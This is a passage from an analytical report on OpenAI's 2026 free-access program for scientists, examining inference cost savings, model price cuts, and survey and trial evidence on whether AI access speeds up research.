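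When the context gets too long, a simple harness drops the oldest messages, which could include the user's original instructions or a warning about a mislabeled column. Compaction instead replaces the earlier conversation with a shorter version, so the agent can continue with the main points.

OpenAI tested two settings, retained reasoning and compaction, on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of two-dimensional puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. The official harness deleted the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol's official score was 7.8%. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness. With both settings enabled, it scored 38.3% and wrote about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI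 estimated that the average human tester would score 48%.

OpenAI ran this comparison itself and reported the two settings together, so their separate effects are unclear. According to The Decoder, François Chollet of ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but found this acceptable if they report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize later found a similar pattern when it tested a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. The model scored 62.7% for $26,000 on the standard harness and 99.9% for $19,000 on one that kept its reasoning and used compaction, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

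Participants in the program probably won't see a sixfold saving, because Codex and ChatGPT Work already used both settings. The test measured what a task costs without them. Puzzle games also depend unusually heavily on remembering earlier discoveries, so the saving may be smaller on other tasks.

Compaction partly conflicts with caching, because it changes the prefix and the server has to process the shorter version as new text. If the harness compacted the context to 20,000 tokens halfway through the worked example, the task would send 2.2 million tokens instead of 3.45 million. The input bill on GPT-6.2 Sol would fall by only about 13%, though, because most of the avoided tokens would have been billed at the low cached price. Producing the shorter version would use up some of that saving. At today's cache prices, compaction is more useful for keeping long tasks going than for making medium-length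 ones cheaper.

Compaction can still prevent a sudden jump in cost. As Daniel Vaughan explains in *The GPT-5.6 Serialisation Tax*, OpenAI charges twice the normal input price and 1.5 times the normal output price for an entire GPT-5.6 request if it has more than 272,000 input tokens. He recommends setting Codex to compact at 250,000 tokens.

### Batching tool calls

An agent that needs to read twelve files can request them one at a time or all at once. Requesting them together is cheaper because the model processes the context fewer times. If the agent in the worked example combined its steps in pairs, it would make 25 requests that each added 4,000 tokens. It would send 1.7 million tokens instead of 3.45 million to get the same information.

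GPT-5.6 can write a short program that calls several tools and processes their results outside the model's context. In OpenAI's example, an agent retrieves 100 company filings. The program can sort them by date and pick out the relevant transactions, so the model only has to read those. Alex Wang of Rogo, a financial AI company, said this method used 21% fewer input tokens in the company's tests, with no loss of quality.

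GPT-5.6 did not always use the feature well. Vaughan writes that earlier models had an explicit instruction to run independent tool calls in parallel, but that OpenAI removed it when it introduced the new method, and GPT-5.6 often ran the calls one after another. A Codex user called MakerOfToys added a written instruction to batch independent calls and tested it on two projects. Model requests fell by slightly more than half on both. Usage, weighted by the price of each kind of token, fell by 45% on a large work project and by 27% on a personal finance app.

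These savings are plausible, since halving the number of requests in the worked example reduces the input bill by 37% at GPT-5.6's cache prices. But the reported savings come from one user's two projects, and some of the batched responses were cut short, which may have exaggerated the savings. Another user found no benefit at the highest effort setting, where the model started more than 20 sub-agents regardless of the instruction. Newer models may already batch more reliably, so participants who use Codex heavily could run a few typical tasks with and without the instruction to see how much of their allowance it saves.

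### Shorter reasoning and smaller models

OpenAI also trained GPT-5.6 to finish tasks in fewer tokens. On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional tasks, Sol at its "low" reasoning setting did better than GPT-5.5 at "high" in the same harness. A researcher who always selects the highest setting may therefore be using up their allowance for little benefit.

Choosing a smaller model can save far more than OpenAI reported saving on its servers. On BrowseComp, which tests whether a model can find obscure facts online, GPT-5.5 scored 84.4% at a total cost of $33.27. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 84.0% for $1.33, about one twenty-fifth of the cost, even before its price fell. This saving applies to searching for and extracting information, and a small model may do much worse on a difficult statistical analysis.

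### What GPT-5.6 Sol did and what people did

On July 29, OpenAI wrote that Sol had "autonomously" rewritten and optimized the kernels its servers use. Sol also started the new draft model's training, monitored it, and intervened when hardware failed or the training became unstable. OpenAI described the same work the next day in its announcement of the price cuts, adding that all of it took place "within a human-led process."

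The two descriptions are compatible. OpenAI's staff had trained Sol to write Triton and Gluon code, built tools to check the results, and decided that lowering serving costs was worth the effort. Within those limits, Sol could apparently write a kernel, test it and try again without someone approving every step. For load balancing and server settings, OpenAI describes Sol more as an assistant that helped engineers analyze traffic and compare options.

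OpenAI did not disclose how many of Sol's kernels failed the checks, how long engineers spent reviewing the rest or how much computing the experiments used. It also did not compare Sol's work with what the same engineers would have achieved without it. The savings may be real, but the published figures do not show how much sooner they arrived because of Sol.

OpenAI has continued to use its models this way. In September, it reported that its engineers had used GPT-6 Astra to find a memory allocation problem that was slowing down Codex in a test environment. Fixing it made each turn respond 25 times faster but raised peak memory use by about 30%. One would expect a gain this large from removing a specific fault, but it can't be repeated every month.

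### The July 30 price cuts

On July 30, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% and of Terra by 20%. It kept Sol's price the same but offered developers a Fast mode that ran Sol up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price.

OpenAI attributed the price cuts to its efficiency work, but their sizes do not closely match the savings it disclosed. A reduction of about 30% in serving costs could not by itself pay for an 80% cut to Luna's price, and it would have justified some cut to Sol's. Unpublished savings from load balancing may explain part of the difference. Competition probably mattered too. The software developer Willison (2026) noted that Luna had cost as much per input token as Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and now cost a fifth as much. Luna had also become cheaper than Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and he moved one of his demonstration sites from Gemini to Luna.

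Three weeks later, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Sol by more than 20%, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI cuts developer pricing for GPT-5.6 Sol model by more than 20%* (2026). The new rates, which OpenAI called promotional, were $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. In September, OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Sol at half those rates, the same price as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. OpenAI credited better inference and caching for the lower prices, and a spokesperson said they were permanent, according to Franzen's *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (2026).

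### How fast prices are falling

After the July price cuts, Latent Space's *GPT 5.6 price cut by 20%-80%* pointed out that Luna now matched the score of GPT-5.4, OpenAI's flagship in March, on a combined index of tests at about a thirteenth of the price per token. The newsletter credited this to GPT-5.6's "recursive self-optimization" and calculated that, at the same rate, the price would fall roughly 2,000-fold in a year.

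Both statements are exaggerated. The savings OpenAI attributed to Sol's work are a small part of a 13-fold drop, most of which probably comes from Luna being smaller and better trained. The yearly rate is extrapolated from a single four-month comparison, and a lower price per token does not save much if the cheaper model needs more tokens.

The research group Epoch AI made a more careful estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026). It found that over three years, the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games fell by about 47% per quarter, or 13-fold per year. For example, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science in January 2025 for about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, Luna did as well for 0.04 cents.

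Prices fell 16- to 19-fold per year in mathematics and 7- to 10-fold in games. The decline was fastest soon after a model first reached a given score, at about 75-fold per year, and slowed to under fivefold two years later. Latent Space projected the first few months of a decline into the future, and this slowdown is a good reason not to.

Other estimates are lower. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated that the price of a given level of performance fell five- to tenfold per year. In *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), Zhu built an index from more than 21,000 posted prices for 3,208 models and found that quality-adjusted prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, or about 52%. Zhu's estimate is probably lower than Epoch AI's partly because Roodman and Bye tracked the cheapest model at each performance level, while Zhu's index covers models across the whole market.

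Zhu also found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling, because newer reasoning models used enough extra tokens to outweigh the lower price per token. For agents, the price per task is the more relevant measure. A laboratory that gives an agent the same work every month will probably see its costs fall, but one that keeps moving to the strongest model and giving it longer tasks may not.

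### What developers pay now

The table applies OpenAI's prices to the 50-request task. The last column includes cache reads and writes but not the model's output. Its figures are calculated as if every model needed the same number of tokens, which is unlikely.

| Model | Input per million tokens | Cached input per million | Output per million | Input bill for the 50-request task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
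| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | $5.00 | $0.50 | $30.00 | $2.40 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (after the August cut) | $4.00 | $0.40 | $20.00 | $1.92 |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | $10.00 | $1.00 | $50.00 | $4.81 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | $8.00 | $0.40 | $40.00 | $2.51 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (November) | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 | $0.63 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | $1.00 | $0.05 | $5.00 | $0.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (from July 30) | $0.20 | $0.02 | $1.20 | $0.10 |
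| GPT-6 Luna (September) | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 | $0.05 |

The cost of running an agent depends heavily on the price of cached input. GPT-6.2 Astra's normal input price is only 20% lower than GPT-6 Astra's, but this task costs 48% less because cached tokens are 60% cheaper.

The best model available costs about as much to use as it did in July. The task's input would have cost $2.40 on GPT-5.6 Sol then and costs $2.51 on GPT-6.2 Astra now, though Astra is much more capable. The large savings come from using a model below the top, such as GPT-6.2 Sol, which does the same task for about a quarter of what GPT-5.6 Sol cost in July.

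OpenAI also charges less to developers who can wait for results. On both GPT-6.2 models, it takes 30% off eligible background requests when it has up to two hours to finish them, and 40% off when it has up to eight. A laboratory that uses the API to classify thousands of images overnight could get the larger discount.

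## Whether lower costs explain the free access

On the day OpenAI announced the program, it also explained how it had made its agents cheaper to run. The Next Web concluded that "cheaper inference is what lets OpenAI give the models away." Lower costs may have led OpenAI to offer more free accounts, but OpenAI did not give them as a reason for the program, and it could probably have afforded the accounts without the savings.

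### Where the claim comes from

When OpenAI announced the program in July, it said it wanted to spread the benefits of AI, speed up research and learn from scientists' feedback. It did not mention the cost of inference. In the engineering post from the same day, OpenAI did not mention the program, but said it hoped to pass future improvements on to users as "more widely available, cost-efficient intelligence." That phrase could describe free accounts for scientists or almost any of its other products.

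The next day, OpenAI wrote more specifically that it was "passing those gains on to customers" through lower prices for Luna and Terra and a faster mode for Sol. It did not include free access for academics among these measures.

The Next Web inferred the link between lower costs and free access, and quoted nobody at OpenAI in support of it. Its main evidence is that the two announcements came in the same week. However, both also came three weeks after OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, and a new model is a natural occasion to publish engineering results and to offer scientists something new.

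The Next Web wrote that the timing was "not an accident" because businesses had grown tired of high AI bills. That gives OpenAI a good reason to advertise its savings to businesses, but it has little to do with giving accounts to biologists. The article also credited Sol's kernel work for the 15% gain in token efficiency, but OpenAI attributed that gain to a better draft model.

OpenAI came closer to linking cost and access in November, when, according to EconoTimes, it said moving new awards to Plus would let it reach more research teams. This statement connects the size of the program to how much each participant can use, but not to any engineering improvement.

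### List price, serving cost and lost revenue

The table shows what a year of the free seats would cost at list price. ChatGPT Plus still cost $20 a month in September, according to Huxiu's *ChatGPT Pro 20X紧急停售，算力都拿去解千禧年难题了？* (2026).

| | Seats | Monthly list price | List value of one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original July target | 100,000 | $200 | $240 million |
| Pilot, as of November | 20,000 | $200 | $48 million |
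| November round, if every seat is filled | 150,000 | $20 | $36 million |

The November round could bring in more than seven times as many people as the pilot, yet it is worth less at list prices. If no recipient invited a collaborator, the round would be worth only $12 million. These values are calculated from public prices because OpenAI has not published a budget for the accounts.

OpenAI's cost per seat depends on how much the participant uses it. Willison (2026) had Codex build a small video game with GPT-5.6 Sol in 52 minutes. He paid through his subscription, but the tokens would have cost $23.28 at developer prices, more than a month of Plus. The same number of tokens would cost about $6.13 on GPT-6.2 Sol today. Developer prices presumably include a profit margin, so OpenAI's own cost is probably lower than either figure. A participant who asks a few questions a week may cost OpenAI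 much less than $20 a month, while one who runs agents every day could cost much more.

OpenAI also loses revenue when it gives a seat to someone who would have bought one. That person would have used the computing anyway, so OpenAI loses the subscription fee but has little extra to serve. With someone who would have stayed on the free version, it loses no fee but has to pay for the extra use. The yearly cost of the program is therefore roughly

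*N* × [*s* × *P* + (1 − *s*) × *c*]

where *N* is the number of seats, *s* is the share of participants who would have paid, *P* is the yearly price and *c* is the yearly cost of serving the extra use.

Suppose that 20% of the people in the November round would have bought Plus, and that serving each of the others costs OpenAI an extra $10 a month. OpenAI has disclosed neither figure. Under these assumptions, the program would cost $7.2 million in lost fees and $14.4 million in computing, for a total of $21.6 million, 40% below the list value.

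### What a 20% saving can pay for

In the same example, a 20% cut in serving costs would have lowered the computing bill from $18 million to $14.4 million. The program's total cost would have fallen by only 14%, because the cut does not reduce lost subscription revenue.

A computing budget that covered 80,000 seats before the cut would cover 100,000 afterward. If the 15% gain in token generation is included and both gains apply in full, the same budget would originally have covered about 70,000. The savings OpenAI quantified could therefore explain up to 30,000 of the original 100,000 seats. Savings from load balancing, which OpenAI has not published, could raise that share.

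The Next Web's claim looks stronger if the savings from serving all of OpenAI's customers count toward the program. If OpenAI had been spending, say, $5 billion a year on inference, a 20% cut would save $1 billion, four times the list value of the original target and easily enough to pay for the accounts. But a company spending that much could also have paid for them without the savings, by spending a little more.

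OpenAI also had other uses for the money, such as the price cuts for Luna and Terra, which left less to pay for free accounts. It didn't change Sol's price until August, so it kept any savings on that model for about three weeks. Some of that money could have gone toward the program, but OpenAI has not said that it did.

### Why the switch to Plus matters more

The move to Plus cut the list price of a seat by 90%, but it reduced OpenAI's costs far less. OpenAI said most pilot participants' usage would have fitted within Plus limits. Those people cost about the same to serve on either plan if they do the same work with the same models. OpenAI saves money mainly on the heaviest users, whose usage is restricted by the lower limits.

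These savings could still be large. If 90 people in a group of 100 each used half of a Plus allowance and the other ten each used eight allowances, the group would use the equivalent of 125 allowances. On Plus, the ten heavy users would be limited to one allowance each, so the total would fall to 55. OpenAI could then more than double the number of participants with the same computing power, without any improvement in engineering.

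The example exaggerates the effect if the pilot had fewer heavy users than that, but the uneven pattern is realistic. Huxiu reported that a heavy user running complex agent tasks can use tens of times, and sometimes over a hundred times, as much computing as an ordinary text chat. OpenAI's explanation for the switch also fits this account better than it fits The Next Web's.

### OpenAI has more money than spare computing

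OpenAI's annualized revenue (roughly its current monthly revenue times 12) had passed $40 billion by late August, according to a Financial Times report that Willison summarized. At that rate, the $240 million list value of the original target is about two days' revenue, and the $36 million for the November round is about eight hours'.

Huxiu reported that OpenAI had raised its expected spending on computing through 2030 to $750 billion. That is 3,000 times the $250 million it has committed to outside research, so the program makes little difference to whether OpenAI makes or loses money.

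Computing capacity is a more plausible constraint. OpenAI wrote in July that demand for its models was "growing faster than capacity." On September 10, it stopped selling new $200 Pro subscriptions because heavy use of GPT-6 Astra was straining its systems. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups* that the company had increased its computing capacity 9.5-fold since 2023.

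OpenAI was therefore turning away people who wanted to pay $200 a month while the pilot was giving academics accounts at about the same level. When capacity is full, a free account can prevent a sale to somebody else, even if the participant would never have paid. If all 20,000 pilot participants had been active during the pause and each had displaced one Pro subscriber, OpenAI would have lost $4 million a month. The real loss was probably much smaller, since most participants used far less than a Pro allowance.

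This shortage gives The Next Web's claim some support, because every improvement in efficiency frees chips for other uses when OpenAI can't quickly buy more. But the savings had not made access plentiful by August, when OpenAI still had far more applications than places and used a lottery.

The program is a small part of the total load. *‘A new renaissance of creativity’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that more than 35 million people were using ChatGPT Work and Codex every week. Even if all 200,000 participants used agents weekly, they would add less than 0.6% to that number.

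### Cheaper models and tighter limits

The long-term fall in prices supports The Next Web's explanation better than the 20% cut does. Roodman and Bye estimate that the price of a given level of performance falls 13-fold each year. At that rate, a year-long award should become much cheaper to serve before it ends, unless the participant moves to stronger models or longer tasks. OpenAI could reasonably have counted on this when it promised access through 2027.

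Changes to OpenAI's paid plans this autumn show that users don't automatically get more as costs fall. In September, the company said it would halve the ChatGPT Work and Codex usage included in the $200 Pro plan without lowering the price. It reversed the decision in late October after subscribers complained. McNeal (2026) reported in *OpenAI caves to backlash and reverses course on reducing ChatGPT usage limits* that the company also promised further efficiency improvements that would let people do more within their limits.

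OpenAI has since combined Plus subscribers' allowances for ordinary chat and Codex into one, and subscribers may now reach their limits up to 40% faster, according to TechRadar's *‘I’m already down 25% in seven minutes!’* (December 1). OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux called the earlier way of counting usage a "billing mistake."

If the change applies to the program's Plus seats, a new award is worth less than it was when OpenAI announced it two weeks earlier. In the worst case, an allowance that covered ten hours of work would now cover about seven. OpenAI's statement that most pilot participants would have stayed within Plus limits also predates the change, so it may no longer be true of the limits new participants get.

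### Why OpenAI chose scientists

Lower costs help explain how many accounts OpenAI can give away, but not why it gives them to scientists. It could have used the savings to improve the free version of ChatGPT for everyone, or kept them as profit.

If OpenAI hopes to turn scientists into paying customers, as the sceptics believe, subscriptions alone would be a slow way to earn the money back. To recover the $21.6 million in the earlier example, OpenAI would need 90,000 additional people (60% of the places in the November round) to pay for a year of Plus, or 30,000 (20%) to pay for three years, not counting the cost of serving them. The return would be better if researchers persuaded their universities or later employers to buy larger contracts.

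Competition is another likely motive. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported that cheap Chinese open-weight models had pressured OpenAI and Anthropic to justify their higher prices, and that customers seemed increasingly interested in cost. Such pressure can lead a company to cut prices or give accounts away even when its costs have not fallen. Anthropic announced free seats for scientists a month later, which suggests that both companies consider researchers worth competing for.

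The feedback OpenAI hopes to get is also valuable, because scientists can recognize errors in their own fields that few other users would notice, such as a statistical test that doesn't suit a particular kind of genetic data. OpenAI wants to sell models that do advanced research, so these reports could be worth paying for, and would have been before the 20% cut too.

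## Whether access makes researchers faster

In a survey, scientists in the pilot estimated that AI lets them work almost twice as fast. Trials with software developers have shown, however, that people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. The program probably saves many participants time, especially on code, but the gain over a whole working week is likely much smaller than they estimated.

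### How OpenAI studied the pilot

Liao and colleagues analyzed 580,186 scientific messages that 1,819 participants sent between August 20 and September 22, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026). The messages came from ordinary ChatGPT, ChatGPT Work and Codex. Participants sent an average of about 66 messages a week each. In July, OpenAI counted 1.3 million people using ChatGPT for advanced science and mathematics, who sent six or seven messages a week each. OpenAI may not have counted messages the same way both times, but the participants were clearly much heavier users than most scientists who use ChatGPT.

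To protect participants' privacy, the researchers did not read any messages. Software labeled each message by research activity, such as reading papers or writing code, and the researchers saw only the labels. They compared seven scientific fields and three age groups, because tasks differ between fields, and experience and responsibilities may affect how scientists use AI. They also surveyed 251 participants about things the messages could not show, such as how much time AI saved.

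Most of the percentages describe the average scientist, so someone who sent 3,000 messages counts no more than someone who sent 30.

### What participants asked for

Reading and writing together made up about 55% of the average scientist's messages. Only 0.4% were requests for the software to carry out a piece of research from start to finish on its own, which is roughly one message per person. These shares do not show where scientists saved the most time, because one request to Codex can start hours of work, while ten messages about a paragraph may take ten minutes.

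Zhicheng Lin, who studies the practice of science at Yonsei University in South Korea, thought scientists were still making fairly limited use of AI for data and software, according to البيان's *580 ألف رسالة تكشف أسرار استخدام العلماء لـChatGPT.. والنتائج مفاجئة* (2026). If Lin is right, many participants have yet to see the largest gains, which respondents reported in coding.

About 68% of participants used the tools to explore or refine research ideas. The researchers counted anyone who sent at least three messages of this kind. 智东西 reported how participants divided this work with ChatGPT:

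- In about 36% of the messages, the scientist had an idea and asked ChatGPT to improve it.
- In about 35%, the scientist supplied a specific question for ChatGPT to work on.
- In about 23%, the scientist asked ChatGPT to propose research questions.
- The remaining 6% or so did not fit any of these groups.

Scientists often asked ChatGPT for suggestions while they were looking for a direction, but usually supplied the question or idea themselves once they were developing a specific project. For example, a marine biologist might first ask what remains unknown about coral bleaching, and later ask ChatGPT to find weaknesses in their own question about one species.

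It is hard to tell whether free ChatGPT access makes researchers faster. A suggestion could save or waste months, depending on how good it is. In *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*, 许 (2026) reports that Chris Liao said it was still unclear how many ideas from AI end up in finished papers.

### How often scientists followed up

The average scientist asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its work after 31.8% of requests. A follow-up counted if it was the scientist's next message about a scientific task in the same conversation and came within seven days. The rate was highest for writing and communication, at 38%, and was 34% for both writing research software and analyzing evidence and theory. Within the same kind of task, scientists followed up more often when the request needed more scientific expertise.

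This figure counts follow-up requests, so it can't be read as an error rate. It includes requests that don't correct a mistake, such as a physicist asking for a shorter version of a good abstract. It leaves out corrections made by hand, such as deleting a false citation, and checks made outside ChatGPT, such as opening the original dataset or repeating a calculation. The figure shows that participants often go back to ask for more, so estimates of time saved have to include the time this takes.

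### The estimate that work goes 1.9 times as fast

Participants in the survey estimated how long the same amount of work, at the same quality, would have taken without AI. The average estimate across eight kinds of research work was about 1.9 times as long as with AI.

| Kind of work | Estimated time without AI for each hour with AI | Share of time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Research software and code | 2.83 hours | 65% |
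| Developing ideas | About 2 hours | About 50% |
| Average of all eight kinds | About 1.9 hours | About 47% |
| Research administration (the lowest) | 1.35 hours | 26% |

How much time AI saves a person therefore depends on their job. By these estimates, a doctoral student who spends eight hours writing code with AI saves almost 15 hours, while a department head who spends eight hours on administration with AI saves less than three.

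A ratio of 1.9 also doesn't mean that a scientist gets 90% more done in a week. If it applies only to the work people do with AI, the gain over the whole week is smaller, because nobody pipettes or teaches faster with ChatGPT. Let *w* be the share of working hours that a scientist spends on AI-assisted work, and *r* the ratio for that work. The week then produces

1 + *w* × (*r* − 1)

times as much as it would without AI. With *r* at 1.9, a scientist who uses AI for half the week would get 45% more done, and one who uses it for a fifth of the week would get 18% more done.

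For many scientists, the share of work done with AI may be closer to a fifth. *AI in Science*, a study by Google and its partners (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), found that scientists reported saving nearly seven hours a week. At 1.9 times normal speed, a person would save that much in just under eight hours of AI-assisted work, or about a fifth of a 40-hour week. This comparison is rough because the two surveys asked different people about different tools, and both relied on scientists' own estimates.

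Respondents may also have left out some of the time they spent checking output. When asked about their experience of the program, 45.4% named the time needed to check and correct output as a difficulty, the most common problem reported. The question about speed specified work of the same quality, so a careful respondent would have included that time, but it is easy to remember that ChatGPT wrote a script in two minutes and forget the half hour spent debugging it.

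Suppose a task takes an hour by hand. With AI, it takes 10 minutes to get a draft and 20 to check it, so the work goes twice as fast. Someone who remembers only half of the checking time will report that it went three times as fast.

### What the 98% were asked

OpenAI reported that 98% of surveyed scientists expect AI to speed up discovery in their field. Respondents imagined an important discovery that would take ten years without AI, then estimated how long it would take with AI. Of the 250 people who answered, 244 expected it to come sooner.

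The 98% includes people with very different expectations. About 22% thought the discovery would take three years or less, about 50% thought it would take four to seven, and roughly another quarter expected AI to save less than three years. Even someone who expected the discovery to take nine years instead of ten would have counted toward the 98%.

The question was also about AI in general over the coming decade, so a chemist who gets little from ChatGPT today but expects much better models by 2030 could sensibly answer "three years." The answers are forecasts, so they do not show that the program has sped up any discovery.

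Mathematicians and statisticians were the most optimistic, with 31% expecting the discovery within three years, compared with 28% in computer science and 10% in engineering. If the seven fields were equally represented, each would have had only about 36 respondents, so the difference between mathematics and computer science could easily be chance, though the gap with engineering is probably real. One likely reason for that gap is that engineers have to build and test things, which takes time even when the design is finished early.

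The researchers also asked why respondents expected faster discovery and found 367 reasons in 224 written answers. Of these reasons, 52% were about completing research tasks faster, 23% about finding more promising questions, and 14% about exploring a wider range of questions.

The forecasts therefore seem to come largely from the same impression as the 1.9 figure. A ten-year project done 1.9 times as fast would take a little over five years, which is in the range that half of the respondents chose. The 98% should not count as separate evidence that AI saves time, because people who feel faster in their own work may be projecting that feeling onto their whole field.

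### Why the survey may overstate the gain

Participants had applied for the program, so most of them already expected AI to be useful. Those who answered the survey had also chosen to do so, and they numbered only 14% of the scientists in the message analysis. A scientist who tried Codex twice and gave up was probably less likely to respond. In a group this keen on AI, enthusiasts probably outweighed any people who responded to complain.

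EconoTimes noted that the study had no separate group working without the tools. Respondents had to estimate how long their work would have taken without AI, which is especially hard for tasks they would not have tried without it. A field biologist who has never learned Python might say that an analysis script would have taken three weeks to write. Without AI, the biologist would probably have used a spreadsheet or asked a colleague.

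Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville doubted the reported gains for a more general reason. Glynn reportedly thinks that people are bad at judging their own productivity, and that AI enthusiasts are worse at it than others.

All three authors have ties to OpenAI. Liao, who is at the University of California, Berkeley, is a paid contractor for the company. Carl Shan works at OpenAI, and Aaron Chatterji holds posts at both OpenAI and Duke University.

 

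These ties do not make the numbers wrong, and the authors published several that are unfavorable to the product, including the share of people who struggled with checking. But OpenAI holds the messages, so outsiders cannot easily sort them again to verify the results.

Nobody checked the software's labels against the messages either, which matters most for findings that depend on a few messages per person. Suppose the software wrongly labeled 1% of unrelated messages as being about research ideas. A scientist who sent 319 messages, none of them about ideas, would get about three false labels on average and have roughly a 60% chance of reaching the three-message threshold. The real error rate could be far lower, and many participants sent fewer messages than that. Still, the 68% figure is less reliable than the finding that reading and writing dominate, which a 1% error rate would barely change.

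### What controlled trials have found

The best-known evidence that people misjudge AI's effect on their speed comes from METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems. In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers working on projects they knew well, and randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. Afterward, the developers estimated that AI had cut their working time by about 20%, but they had taken about 20% longer with it (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*).

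A task that took these developers an hour without AI would have taken them 72 minutes with it, but they would have believed it took 48, overestimating their speed by a factor of 1.5. If the pilot's participants overestimated by the same factor, their estimated speedup of 1.9 would fall to about 1.3, still a useful gain. But there is no particular reason to expect the same factor, since the people, tasks and tools were all different.

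The slowdown is out of date because the developers used tools from early 2025, and today's agents can finish tasks that those tools could not. The gap between the developers' perceived and measured speed is more relevant to the program, because better software does not necessarily make people better at estimating how long a task would have taken without it.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with newer tools, but concluded that its data were unreliable. More and more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. A trial will underestimate the gain from AI if the developers who gain most stay away. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably changed who signed up. Some developers ran several agents at once, so it was hard to measure their time on each task.

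A similar trial with scientists would face the same difficulties. Someone who has just won a free year of ChatGPT may not agree to give it up for half of their tasks.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a way to avoid this problem. In a pilot published on November 30, all participants used AI and were randomly assigned either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Each had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

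That number compares two AI models on a single engineering task, whereas the similar-looking 1.9 from OpenAI's survey compares AI with no AI across a scientist's work. It has the advantage of being based on the script's running time, so nobody had to guess how productive they had been. The design also suits the program, because many applicants who miss out will use a weaker model instead of none. OpenAI could randomly give some participants a newer model and others an older one, then compare how long they take on the same data analysis.

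### Evidence from whole organizations

Measuring one task does not show how much more an organization produces. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied this at 718 companies, using records of 300 million work events such as code changes and calendar entries. The companies adopted AI coding tools at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare changes at companies that had just adopted them with changes at those that had not.

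Developers became more productive at writing code, but their companies' software output did not rise to match. With agents, the obstacle was code review, in which colleagues check a change before accepting it. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. The study was not a randomized trial, and companies that adopt early may differ from those that wait. But its data came from recorded activity rather than people's impressions, and the result fits the pilot participants' complaint about checking.

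Academic laboratories often have no formal code review, so a doctoral student may keep more of the time saved, but only because nobody else checks the code for mistakes.

The most favorable evidence comes from the AI company Anthropic. METR examined research there for 11 weeks and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. Its estimates of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analyzed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when it included other companies' models. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

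Even if the central estimate is right, it is weak evidence of how much a biologist with a Plus seat would gain. AI researchers do most of their work on computers, can test many ideas automatically and have far more computing power for running agents. Their gain is better evidence of what is possible under good conditions.

### How the lottery could serve as an experiment

OpenAI's August lottery created the comparison group that its study lacked. Because the lottery assigned accounts by chance, winners and losers should be alike on average in talent, funding and enthusiasm for AI. If the winners later get more done, the accounts are the likely reason. Everyone in the draw had applied, so self-selection would not distort the comparison, but the result would hold only for people who want such accounts.

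To use the draw as an experiment, independent researchers would need the list of entrants, permission to study them and the result of the draw. They could then count each team's preprints and public code before and after August. They would not need to read any ChatGPT messages, so they would avoid the privacy problem that kept people from checking the labels.

The comparison should be between whole teams, because each award could cover up to five people. It should also include every winner, even those who never logged in. Dropping inactive winners would mean comparing the keenest winners with all of the losers.

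Some losers would have bought a subscription, had access through their university or joined the pilot later. The researchers can correct for this by dividing the difference in output by the difference in access:

effect of access = (*Y*₁ − *Y*₀) / (*A*₁ − *A*₀)

Here *Y*₁ and *Y*₀ are the average output of winning and losing teams, and *A*₁ and *A*₀ are the shares of each group with Pro-level access. Suppose winning teams average 1.10 new preprints and losing teams 1.00, while 90% of winners and 40% of losers have access. The effect of access is then 0.10 / 0.50, or 0.20 preprints per team. This assumes that winning affects output only through access.

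The draw was probably large enough to give a clear answer. Suppose there were 2,000 winning teams and 8,000 eligible losing ones, and that teams average one preprint in six months with a standard deviation of 1.5. The standard error of the difference between the groups would be

1.5 × √(1/2,000 + 1/8,000) ≈ 0.04 preprints

The experiment has about an 80% chance of detecting a rise of roughly 10% in the average winning team's output, because a rise that size is 2.8 times the standard error. If access let teams produce 90% more, the difference would be obvious even if many losing teams had bought their own accounts.

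The main weakness is that many papers take longer than the three months between the lottery and the November expansion, when OpenAI began offering Plus grants to eligible people on the waitlist. Researchers could look first at quicker measures, such as public code or short work diaries kept by both groups. After November, the experiment would increasingly compare Pro-level access with Plus. That comparison would also be useful, since OpenAI has moved all new awards to Plus, the cheaper plan.

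Awarding grants in the order people apply makes the new round harder to study, because early applicants may be better organized or keener on AI. If the 50,000 grants run out, though, researchers could compare the last people to get one with those who applied just too late, since people who applied an hour apart are unlikely to differ much in other ways.

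## Whether faster researchers mean better science

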